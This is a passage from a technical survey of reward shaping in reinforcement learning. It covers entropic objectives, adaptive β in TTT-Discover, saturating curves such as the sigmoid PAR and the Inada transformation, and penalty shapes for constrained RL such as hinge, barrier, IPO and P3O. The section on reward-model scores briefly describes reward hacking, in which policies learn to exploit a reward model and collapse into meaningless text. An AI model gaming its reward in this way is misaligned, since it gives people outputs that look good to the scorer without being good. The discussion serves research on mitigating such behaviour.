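where f always lies between −1 and 1, so only the first factor can blow up or vanish. Granados and Pacheco compute its exponent for every sample in a batch, then subtract the largest exponent if β is positive or the smallest if β is negative. Finally they clip what remains to a fixed range, from −5 to 5 in their robot experiments. The subtraction rescales all the gradients in a batch equally. Clipping, however, changes their relative sizes, so the critic no longer minimises exactly the original error when many samples hit the bound. With these changes, all four values of β produced optimal policies on CartPole.

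The policy update also avoids exponentials, because it uses a deterministic policy and follows the gradient of the log-scale critic. The full algorithm builds on TD3, an existing method for continuous control. Granados and Pacheco prove that its approximate update improves a policy stored as a table with separate entries for each state, but their proof does not cover neural networks.

They then tested whether β still controlled risk. On an inverted pendulum with noisy rewards on one side, their agent preferred the noisy side at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1, with a high average return in both cases. They next used Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, three robots simulated in MuJoCo. The noise had a mean of zero, so an ordinary agent had no reason to avoid it. Its standard deviation per step was 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Over ten random seeds, the agent spent little time in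 the noisy regions and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It did better than the earlier exponential actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues on all three robots, and better than a variance-based method on Ant.

These robot tests used small values of β, between −0.05 and −0.0025, which fits the sample-share formula. If a robot spends 100 steps in a region where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 per step, it accumulates a standard deviation of 100 without discounting, so β = −0.01 already gives |βσ| = 1. A better critic does not remove every problem. In a grid world where the agent had to avoid a cliff, β = −10 made the values explode even though the method stored them in a table instead of a network, and the agent never reached its destination. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their stabilisers may not suffice in all settings and that each task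 needs its own β.

### Claims of robustness and faster learning

Noorani and colleagues are more optimistic about exponentiation and report that it improves both robustness and sample efficiency. They trained policies to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, over ten random seeds, and also ran a two-link pendulum task called Acrobot. At the original pole length, average performance did not differ significantly between the ordinary and exponential objectives. As the pole length changed, performance in the worst tenth of episodes fell quickly for the ordinary policies and more slowly for those trained with a negative β. This agrees with the worst-case form of the objective, though the tasks are small and the networks had only 16 hidden units on the pole task and 64 on Acrobot.

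The evidence for faster learning is harder to interpret. On the pole task, the exponential versions performed about as well after 2,000 episodes as an ordinary actor-critic did after 5,000. But positive and negative β both helped, so risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation. The exponential also changes the relative sizes of updates, which may have suited the chosen learning rates.

On Acrobot, a plain policy gradient failed, while the exponential version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. Noorani and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit baseline. The exponential objective exp(βR)/β expands to 1/β + R + βR²/2 + …, where only the constant 1/β is a baseline in the usual sense. The terms from R² onward depend on the sampled return and change what the agent optimises. A designer who mainly wants less noisy gradients can use an ordinary baseline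 instead.

These results are compatible with the failures that Granados and Pacheco found. The actor-critic runs on the pole task used |β| of at most 0.01. Since returns were at most 200, exp(βR) stayed between 0.14 and 7.4. At β = 1, the same algorithm would have had to represent values as large as e^200.

### Searching for a single record solution

Since 2025, language-model researchers have used a positive β for a different purpose. When a model can make many attempts at a problem and only the best one counts, an occasional excellent answer matters more than a high average. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective to raise the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. At β = 2, w − 1 for a correct answer is 4.6 if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and 0.09 if it solves it 90% of the time.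 The ordinary advantages are 0.95 and 0.1, so the exponential shifts learning strongly towards the harder problem.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to open problems in mathematics and engineering. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on one problem solely to beat the best known solution. If the fastest known program for some calculation takes 2,000 microseconds, a version that takes 1,900 may need a real breakthrough, yet with a reward of 1/runtime its reward would be only about 5% higher. The entropic objective suits this goal because, as β grows, it approaches the maximum reward the policy can produce.

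A constant β proved hard to set across tasks. Early in training, rewards are widely spread, so a large β makes the updates unstable. Later, rewards are close together, so a small β weights the answers almost equally, and the advantages shrink towards zero as improvements become harder to find. A constant β may cause less trouble with pass-or-fail rewards than with runtimes or mathematical bounds, which have no common scale. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards cannot exceed 0.5, and at β = 2 the effective share of samples never falls below 42%.

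Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose β separately for each group of answers that start from the same earlier solution. Given N rewards r_1, …, r_N, they define each answer's share of the weight as

q_n = exp(βr_n) / Σ_m exp(βr_m)

and search for the β at which the divergence from equal shares reaches a fixed budget:

Σ_n q_n log(N q_n) = ln 2

A budget of ln 2 is the divergence that results when half of the answers share the weight equally and the other half get none. For a large group with normally distributed rewards, the divergence is β²σ²/2, so this budget sets βσ to about 1.18 and the effective share to 25%.

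The budget also limits the influence of outliers. Whatever the rewards, one answer can receive at most 31% of the weight in a group of 64, or 81% in a group of four. The divergence rises steadily with β, so bisection finds the right value if one exists. No such value exists if half or more of the answers tie for the highest reward, because even an infinite β then spreads the weight over at least half of the group.

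### A group of four rewards

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The budget of ln 2 gives β = 1.45. TTT-Discover then divides each answer's exponentiated reward by the average of the other three and subtracts 1. Because that average leaves out the answer being scored, the estimated gradient for a given β has the right direction on average, though it tends to be too large.

| Reward | Group standardisation | Share of weight, β = 1.45 | Entropic advantage, β = 1.45 | Entropic advantage at β = 2 if rewards are 1.00 to 1.03 |
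|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | 1% | −0.97 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 4% | −0.87 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 18% | −0.34 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 77% | 8.87 | 0.04 |

Group standardisation raises the probability of the two better answers, whereas the entropic update raises only the best one, by a large amount, and lowers the second best. The entropic advantages sum to more than zero across the group, so the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones. This imbalance is strongest in small groups.

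The last column shows the late stage of training, when the rewards are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. A constant β of 2 leaves hardly any signal. The adaptive rule raises β to about 145 and restores exactly the advantages of the first group. As with group standardisation, adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the result. The rule therefore also magnifies measurement noise once real differences between answers have disappeared. The designer should check that a reward difference of 0.01 is repeatable before training with such a large β.

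### What the ablations show

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the design mainly on TriMul, a competition to write a fast matrix-processing program for graphics chips. Each run sampled 25,600 answers over 50 steps. They varied the training objective and whether the model could build on earlier solutions. The table gives the runtime of the best program in microseconds. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

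| Training objective | Building on earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 1,484 | not tested |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

When the model started from scratch each time, the objective made almost no difference. When it could build on earlier solutions, training on average reward gained little over no training, and the exponential with adaptive β cut the runtime by a further 39%. With constant β, improvements diminished late in the run, which fits the explanation above. However, the comparison reports only one best program per configuration on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that a β schedule tuned to the task might narrow the gap.

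A follow-up, *Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested the same choices on computer chips. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite part of an industrial processor and measured the product of the circuit's area and delay. The best design cut this product by 35.7% with training on average reward, by 45.3% with the entropic objective and the ln 2 budget, and by 59.4% when a controller also adjusted the budget during training. The controller raises or lowers the budget according to measurements such as how far the model has moved from its starting point and how many groups have identical rewards.

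Each of these figures comes from one random seed, and the case for the controller was weaker when the comparison was repeated. Over four seeds, the best reward averaged 0.67 higher with the controller than with a fixed budget, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.51). For scale, the original circuit scores 11.1. The controller's results did vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against 1.48 for the fixed budget. The gain from the entropic objective itself is also uncertain, because its single run beat the average-reward run by 2.7 points, less than two standard deviations of the fixed-budget results.

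On a second circuit the controller scored 12.55 against 9.86, again with one seed. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the controller raised the budget only after the model's breakthrough, so the increase cannot have caused it. On the first circuit, a preset schedule that lowered the budget from 1.1 to 0.3 gave a 49.8% reduction, while one that raised it from 0.3 to 1.1 gave 32.5%, worse than training on average reward. For now, a fixed ln 2 is the simpler choice, and a designer who wants to adjust it should run several seeds.

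Other groups have adopted the recipe without testing the exponential separately. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses it with the ln 2 target to train a smaller model in groups of 16 answers. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains only a small model that proposes changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. Freezing the small model as well lowered the score on a shape-packing problem from 91.89 to 84.85. This supports training during the search but is not evidence about the choice of β.

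### Loss of variety

An update that rewards only the best answer in each group can narrow the search too early. *CURIO* (2026) notes that a larger β may reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but could lead to better results. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of algorithms among correct answers to four mathematical problems as entropy, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally common families of algorithm. Under TTT-Discover, the average fell to 0.65 bits by the fifth round of training.

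Their remedy is to train five small sets of additional weights on the same model and give a bonus to answers on which the five disagree. The bonus grows with β up to a cap. The adaptive rule raises β when the rewards in a group become similar, which often happens as the answers converge, so the bonus tends to grow when variety falls. With the bonus, variety averaged about 1.42 bits, and the best reward improved on three of the four problems. Riaz and colleagues blame the loss of variety on training for average reward, but it also occurred in their baseline, which already used the entropic objective with adaptive β. Exponentiation therefore does not prevent the collapse, and a designer who uses it for search should track the variety of answers alongside the best score.

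## Flattening the objective with bounded and saturating curves

A positive β in the entropic objective gives the best results more weight. Designers often want the opposite, because a very high score may add nothing of value or may come from a scoring error. A curve that flattens as the score rises reduces the extra reward for each further increase. It also leaves the policy less to learn from differences between scores on the flat part, so the designer has to decide which scores belong on the steep part.

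### The exponential kernel in robot locomotion

Robots that learn to walk usually earn reward for matching a commanded speed. A common curve is the exponential kernel

k(e) = exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speed. In this formula σ is a tolerance that the designer chooses, not a standard deviation. The reward is 1 for perfect tracking, 0.37 at an error of σ, and close to zero for large errors.

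*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) explains why a bounded curve helps. When the penalty was simply the size of the error, it was so high early in training that the robot scored better by falling over, which ended the episode, than by carrying on. A bell-shaped curve caps the penalty for a bad step and makes falling less attractive.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, use the following rewards for the four-legged robot ANYmal, with σ = 0.5 for both tracking terms:

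| Quantity | Curve | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error in horizontal velocity | Exponential kernel | 1.0 |
| Error in turning rate | Exponential kernel | 0.5 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | Linear | 0.125 |
| Vertical velocity | Square | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rates | Square | −0.05 |
| Change in action between steps | Square | −0.01 |
| Joint torque | Square | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | Square | −0.00000025 |
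| Unwanted contacts | Count | −1.0 |

Perfect tracking earns the maximum of 1.5 per step, but the penalties are unbounded. Bouncing at a vertical speed of 0.87 m/s incurs a penalty large enough to cancel that reward.

### Choosing the tolerance

The magnitude of the kernel's slope is (2e/σ²) exp(−e²/σ²). It peaks at 0.86/σ when e = σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. It falls to 0.07/σ at 2σ and to 0.0007/σ at 3σ, less than a thousandth of the peak.

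This slope determines how much the rewards of similar actions differ. The table shows how much reward a robot gains by reducing its speed error by 0.1 m/s from three starting values.

| σ (m/s) | From 2.0 to 1.9 | From 1.0 to 0.9 | From 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000004 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

For any given error, the slope is steepest when σ equals that error. A small σ therefore rewards precision but gives almost no guidance when the error is large, while a large σ gives guidance at large errors but does little to reward precision. With σ = 0.5, a robot that stands still when told to move at 2 m/s gains practically nothing from its first attempts to walk. If those attempts make its body bob at 0.1 m/s, the penalty under the ANYmal table is 0.02 per step, so the robot gets a higher reward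 for standing still.

One remedy is to start with easy commands. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an agent fails to gather enough reward if most commands are for high speeds, and widens the range of speeds only as the tracking reward improves. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) still uses such a curriculum. Another remedy is to adjust the tolerance to the current tracking error during training, as Xie et al. do in *KungfuBot* to teach a humanoid robot to copy fast movements. They report significantly lower errors than earlier methods, but their system also differs in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tolerance.

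A designer can also start the policy close to the target. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to follow 40 recorded motions. The policy outputs corrections to the recorded joint positions rather than choosing positions from scratch, and the corrections start near zero. Without these corrections, training needed 23% more iterations to reach the target return, averaged over three random seeds, so the flat region slowed learning but did not prevent it. Chen's method passes gradients through a learned model of the robot, so the kernel's slope affects policy updates more directly than in PPO.

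Different quantities need different tolerances. *MimicAll* (2026), which also trains humanoids to follow motions, uses kernel scales from 0.25 for joint positions to 2.5 for joint velocities.

The kernel also makes the policy tolerant of occasional large errors. If a robot tracks perfectly half the time and is off by 3σ the other half, its average reward is 0.50. A robot that is always off by σ earns 0.37, although its mean squared error is 4.5 times smaller. *HuMBLE* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the squared error from an exponential term. With its settings, the squared term contributes most of the slope once the normalised error exceeds about 0.25, so large errors still matter, but the reward no longer has a lower bound.

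*KinTwin* (2025), which trains models of the human body to reproduce recorded movement, replaces the exponential with squared errors and adds a constant reward for staying alive. It cites earlier work in which squared error gave more precise tracking. Very close to the target, the two curves have the same shape, since exp(−e²/σ²) is approximately 1 − e²/σ². Any difference in precision must therefore come from larger errors or from the size of the tracking terms relative to the rest of the reward.

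### A sigmoid for reward-model scores

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores have no natural maximum, and a policy can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r_ref of an answer to the same prompt from the starting model:

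reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

This S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, runs from 0 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models, its value is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference.

The sigmoid is steepest where the scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts. Raising the difference from −1 to 1 adds 0.46 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds only 0.02. An answer that exploits the reward model to get an enormous score therefore gets little more reward than a good answer. The comparisons determine only differences between scores, so without subtracting r_ref the policy could start on a flat part of the curve. Fu and colleagues found that uncentred versions gave consistently lower win rates, and that a single reference answer per prompt was enough.

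Bounding the reward also helps the critic. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every reward lies between −1 and 1. With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to be of much use for their own runs. The part of the return that comes from PAR has a variance of at most 0.25, because the policy receives this reward only once, at the end of the answer, and its value lies between 0 and 1.

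In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, with PPO for one pass through the data. Another language model then judged its answers against those of the starting model, with a correction for answer length. The starting model scored 4.56 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a separate test.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
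| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Models trained on the unchanged score collapsed completely. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one of them produced a meaningless string of technical and ornamental words. Clipping failed just as badly, probably because its ceiling rose with the average score. Plain rescaling did nearly as well as PAR, so this table is better evidence for a bound than for the S shape. The shape may matter more in longer runs, since the rescaled version's win rate fell during a second pass through the data while PAR's stayed high.

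Saturation slows exploitation but doesn't stop it. The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, a score difference of 1.4. Above that level, the policy can still gain up to 0.2 in reward by pushing the score higher.

Results on a second dataset depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero on unchanged scores, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. GRPO has no critic, but the win rate of Llama3.1-8B still fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on unchanged scores, and it ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen did slightly better under GRPO without PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the human comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 0.74 on Llama. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve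 the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the model good for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training.

### The Inada transformation

A sigmoid flattens low scores as well as high ones. That is a drawback when the score measures harm, because the difference between a bad answer and a terrible one then almost disappears. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, flatten only the upper side. They name their curve after the Inada conditions in economics, under which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. In the version they selected, the transformed score is

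- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ
- b(r − τ) if r is at or below it

The penalty factor b sets the slope below the threshold. With b = 2, the slope is 2 below the threshold and 1 just above it, then falls as the score rises. The curve has no upper or lower bound, so unlike PAR, it doesn't protect a critic from extreme values.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2B for the policy and for two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the unchanged helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, the policy trained with the transformation had a win rate of 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.61 and 0.52.

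The next table shows the results of removing one half of the curve at a time, with τ = 0 throughout. Each cell gives the win rate, followed by the win rate with ties counted as half a win.

| Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | b = 2 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Logarithm | b = 1 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.07 / 0.27 |
| Linear | b = 2 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.59 |

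Removing the extra steepness below the threshold made the policy avoid answering, which is harmless but useless. Replacing the logarithm above the threshold with a straight line changed much less, and helpfulness improved. This experiment therefore provides only weak support for flattening the upper side.

The evasiveness is also hard to explain from the curve. With b = 1, the slope is never greater than that of the plain sum, so harmlessness should have less influence on the policy. Results at other settings were erratic too. With the straight line above the threshold, raising b from 2 to 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25, even though it penalized harmful answers more heavily. Such swings suggest that training runs vary a lot or that the method is very sensitive to its settings. A designer should repeat the comparison over several seeds before relying on a particular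 b.

### Loss aversion across several objectives

The Inada transformation belongs to a family of loss-averse curves, which are steeper for losses than for gains. Another such curve is 1 − exp(−x), which the entropic objective with β = −1 in effect applies to whole returns. With several objectives, the designer can apply 1 − exp(−x) to each score and add up the results.

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores −0.5 for both. The plain sum ranks the first answer higher, 0 to −1. Applying the exponential curve to each score before summing ranks the second higher, −1.3 to −18.1, as does the Inada curve with b = 2, −2 to −4.6. Sigmoids rank the first higher, 1 to 0.76, because they limit how much a very low score can lower the total. Using a bounded curve for each objective can therefore let the policy sacrifice one of them completely.

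The exponential curve has the opposite weakness, because further gains in an already high score add almost nothing. Improving one score from 3 to 6 adds only 0.05, while letting another fall from 0 to −0.2 subtracts 0.22. A designer can keep the exponential for negative scores and use log(1 + x) for positive ones. The same improvement then adds 0.56, which outweighs the loss. All these curves depend on where zero lies and on the units of each score, so the designer has to fix both before comparing objectives.

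### Effects on advantages

The following example applies four curves to answers that score −3, 0, 3 and 6. The kernel uses σ = 3, and its error is the distance from a target of 6. The Inada curve uses b = 2 and τ = 0. The table gives the advantages after group standardisation.

| Score | Unchanged | Kernel | Sigmoid | Inada | 1 − exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.34 | −0.86 | −1.50 | −1.69 | −1.73 |
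| 0 | −0.45 | −0.81 | −0.32 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The kernel gives the two worst answers nearly the same reward, because both are far from the target, and concentrates the update on the best one. The other three curves give the two best answers nearly the same reward. Under the Inada and exponential curves, the answer that scores 0 gains probability, because the worst answer pulls the average reward below that answer's reward. These policies mainly learn to avoid the worst answer.

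Group standardisation partly undoes saturation. If four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8, their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.993 and 1.000, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The policy is still pushed strongly towards the highest-scoring answer. This may be another reason PAR helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues' PPO also normalises advantages, but it does so over a whole batch and after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the scores saturate, that penalty makes up more of the reward.

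### Flattening does not limit the cost

A flattened score still contains no information about the quantities that a penalty would measure. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained one policy on the speed-tracking reward alone, and that policy maximised tracking without limiting any of the quantities that the full reward penalised.

In the delivery example, replacing the score with log(1 + score) gives 0.69 for careful driving, 1.10 for brisk and 1.61 for reckless. Without a penalty, reckless driving is still the best action. With a penalty, brisk driving is best for λ between 0.64 and 2.03, instead of between 2.5 and 5. Setting λ = 4, which used to select brisk driving, now selects careful driving, so a designer who changes the curve has to set the weight again.

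A hard ceiling can make the weight easier to choose. If the operator has no use for a score above 2, the designer can cap the score there. Brisk and reckless driving then earn the same before the penalty, and any λ between 0 and 5 selects brisk driving. But brisk driving still has a cost of 0.2. If the contract allows only 0.1, neither the ceiling nor the logarithm gives the designer a fixed weight that reliably meets the limit.

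## Choosing the shape of the penalty

Most of the penalties so far were fixed multiples of the cost. A designer can instead build the limit into the penalty, for example by penalizing only the cost above the limit or by making the penalty rise steeply as the cost approaches it. Some of these shapes can hold the delivery robot at an average cost of 0.1 with one fixed setting, which a linear penalty cannot do reliably. The shape also affects whether the policy's cost ends up above or below the limit, by how much, and how small the training steps have to be.

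### Five shapes on one problem

Suppose the task is to maximise x while keeping x at or below 1. Here x is both the score and the constrained quantity, and the solution is x = 1. The multiplier there is also 1, because raising the limit slightly raises the best score by the same amount.

| Penalty | Objective to maximise | Where it settles | Penalty's slope at x = 0.5 | Penalty's slope at x = 1.5 |
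|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x − λx | Nowhere (all x tie if λ = 1) | λ | λ |
| Hinge | x − ρ max(0, x − 1) | 1, if ρ > 1 | 0 | ρ |
| Quadratic | x − ρ max(0, x − 1)² | 1 + 1/(2ρ) | 0 | ρ |
| Logarithmic barrier | x + (1/t) log(1 − x) | 1 − 1/t | 2/t | Undefined |
| Exponential | x − exp(10(x − 1)) | 0.77 | 0.07 | 1,484 |

With the linear penalty, x grows without end if λ is below 1 and falls without end if λ is above 1.

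The quadratic penalty always leaves x above its limit of 1. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small excess is barely penalized, and x rises until the penalty's slope matches the score's slope of 1. A weight ρ of 10 gives x = 1.05, and a weight of 100 gives 1.005. The penalty's curvature is 2ρ, and gradient ascent settles only if the step size is below 1/ρ, so cutting the excess by a factor of ten also cuts the largest usable step size by a factor of ten. The designer could lower the limit to cancel the excess, but the size of the excess depends on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is rarely known in advance. Augmented Lagrangian methods remove the excess by adding a linear term with an adjustable multiplier to the quadratic penalty.

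The hinge penalty gives the right optimum for any ρ above 1, but its slope jumps at the limit, so steps of a fixed size make x bounce around the optimum. With a step size of 0.1, ρ = 2 and a start at 0.95, x alternates between 0.95 and 1.05. With ρ = 10, x drops from 1.05 to 0.15 and takes nine steps to climb back. Its average over the cycle is 0.60, even though the optimum is still 1.

The barrier's slope grows without bound as x approaches 1, which keeps the optimum inside the limit, but a single step can still cross it. With t = 100 and a step size of 0.1, x moves from 0.95 to 1.03, where the logarithm is undefined. The formula for the barrier's gradient, −1/(t(1 − x)), has the wrong sign there, so code that uses it without checking the limit will push x further out.

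The exponential penalty is defined everywhere and also acts before x reaches the limit. If the rate is k instead of 10, x settles at 1 − ln(k)/k. Raising k to 100 brings x up to 0.95, but makes the penalty's slope at x = 1.5 about 5 × 10^23. Even with k = 10, one gradient step with step size 0.1 takes x from 1.5 to about −147, and x needs almost 1,500 steps to return. Clipping the gradient prevents this jump by making the penalty effectively linear far outside the limit.

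The effect of each of these settings depends on the scale of the score. If the score changes from x to 20x, a hinge with ρ = 2 no longer stops x from growing, and with a quadratic at ρ = 10, x settles at 2 instead of 1.05. With the exponential, x settles at 1.07 instead of 0.77, which puts it over the limit. With a barrier at t = 10, x moves from 0.9 to 0.995 and stays within the limit.

### Why a hinge can be exact

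A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solutions as the constrained one. For the hinge, this follows from the zero duality gap. Let J* be the best feasible return and λ* the multiplier at which D(λ) is lowest. Since the gap is zero, every policy satisfies

J_R(π) − λ* (J_C(π) − d) ≤ J*

A policy that exceeds the limit by v can therefore return at most J* + λ*v. The hinge subtracts ρv, which leaves at most J* − (ρ − λ*)v. If ρ is above λ*, this is less than J*, so every policy that violates the constraint scores below the best feasible one. Feasible policies receive no penalty and keep their order. ρ has to be strictly above λ* because at equality a violating policy can tie with the best feasible one. In the problem above, ρ = 1 gives every x from 1 upwards the same penalized return.

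For a quadratic penalty, the same argument shows that a policy exceeding the limit by v has a penalized return of at most J* + λ*v − ρv². This bound is above J* only when v is between 0 and λ*/ρ, so a small violation can raise the penalized return above J*, but the optimal policy never exceeds the limit by more than λ*/ρ.

In the delivery example with d = 0.1, λ* is 5. A hinge with ρ = 6 on the average cost gives 1.5 for the equal mix of careful and brisk driving, 1.4 for always driving briskly, 1 for always driving carefully and −1.4 for always driving recklessly. The equal mix is now the only best policy.

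### Penalising the average or each sample

That result depends on applying the hinge to the average cost. Code that applies it to each episode's cost solves a different problem.

Write φ for the penalty curve. If the penalty is φ(J_C − d), the chain rule gives its gradient as

φ′(J_C − d) × ∇J_C

where φ′ is the slope of the curve. The direction of the cost gradient is the same for every shape, and only its size changes. Each shape is therefore a rule for choosing λ from the current average cost. The hinge uses 0 below the limit and ρ above it, the quadratic uses 2ρ times the excess, and the barrier uses 1/t divided by the remaining slack. In practice, the designer can measure the average cost of a batch, compute λ = φ′, and subtract λ × cost from each reward as usual. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, used the same factor with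 a quadratic penalty to keep the variance of the return below a limit.

If the penalty is E[φ(c)], where c is the cost of one episode, the shape of φ affects which distributions of cost training favors. Compare a policy whose cost is always 1 with one whose cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability, under a limit of 1. Both have an average cost of 1, so a quadratic penalty on the average's excess over the limit is zero for both. If the penalty is instead applied to each episode's excess, with coefficient ρ, it is still zero for the first policy but averages ρ/2 for the second. A penalty that steepens as cost rises therefore discourages variable costs. A fixed penalty for each violation favors rare, severe violations over frequent, small ones, because one huge violation is penalized less than two small ones.

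If the hinge is applied to each episode with ρ = 6, the delivery robot's three actions have the same values as before (1, 1.4 and −1.4). But the equal mix of careful and brisk driving has a value of 1.2, the average of 1 and 1.4, instead of 1.5. The best policy is then to always drive briskly, which has an average cost of twice the limit. Raising ρ above 10 makes always driving carefully the best policy, and no value of ρ makes the mix better than both.

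Penalising the average is also difficult because training only has a noisy estimate of it. For a policy exactly at the limit, the estimate is too high in about half of all batches, so a hinge applies an average multiplier of about ρ/2. Noise distorts steeper curves more. If the estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, an exponential with k = 10 inflates the average multiplier by a factor of 7.4. Larger batches reduce this effect.

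### IPO and P3O

In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) added a logarithmic barrier to PPO for each limit. They prove that the optimum of the barrier problem is within m/t of the best feasible value, where m is the number of limits. In the one-variable problem, where m = 1, the loss is exactly 1/t. Their proof assumes that any point where the gradient is zero is the global optimum, which is true of convex problems but not of neural networks in general.

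In their experiments, larger values of t gave higher return and higher cost but slower convergence, so a designer can find a suitable t by binary search. In the Point-Gather task, a simulated agent collects apples and should avoid bombs. With a limit of one bomb per episode, IPO collected about 0.25 bombs and almost matched the return of unconstrained PPO. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which solves an approximate constrained problem at every update, collected about one bomb. Liu and colleagues also report that IPO did better than a Lagrangian method, but they attribute that method's worst result to a bad starting multiplier and learning rate, so the comparison partly reflects tuning.

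In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied a hinge to the estimated average cost. Their algorithm, P3O, can start from a policy that breaks the limit, which IPO cannot do without a separate recovery phase. They prove that the hinge is exact when its weight is at least the largest multiplier, but the tie at ρ = 1 shows that the weight must be strictly greater.

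They also explain why the weight should not be much larger than necessary. Each update estimates the new policy's return and cost from states that the old policy visited. The worst-case error from this mismatch is proportional to ρm√δ, where δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. A large weight therefore magnifies the error unless the policy changes very little at each update.

The next table gives their own results over five random seeds. AntCircle rewards a four-legged robot for moving in a wide circle but limits the time it spends outside a narrower safe region. FOCOPS computes an ideal constrained update, then fits the network to it.

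| Method | AntCircle return | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather return | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

P3O had the highest return on both tasks. Part of its lead on AntCircle may come from using more of the allowed cost, since the Lagrangian version left almost half of it unused. On PointGather, P3O's average cost was slightly above the limit.

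*CSPO*, by a different team promoting its own method, tests IPO and P3O on nine robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and the same penalty setting for every task. IPO finished above the limit on eight tasks, with costs from 25.6 on Swimmer to 34.7 on CarButton. On Hopper, it had a return of 186 at a cost of 27.1, while P3O had a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. Tuning t for each task might have helped IPO, but the results show that a barrier does not guarantee that costs stay within the limit when training uses finite steps and noisy costs.

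### Penalties that act before the limit

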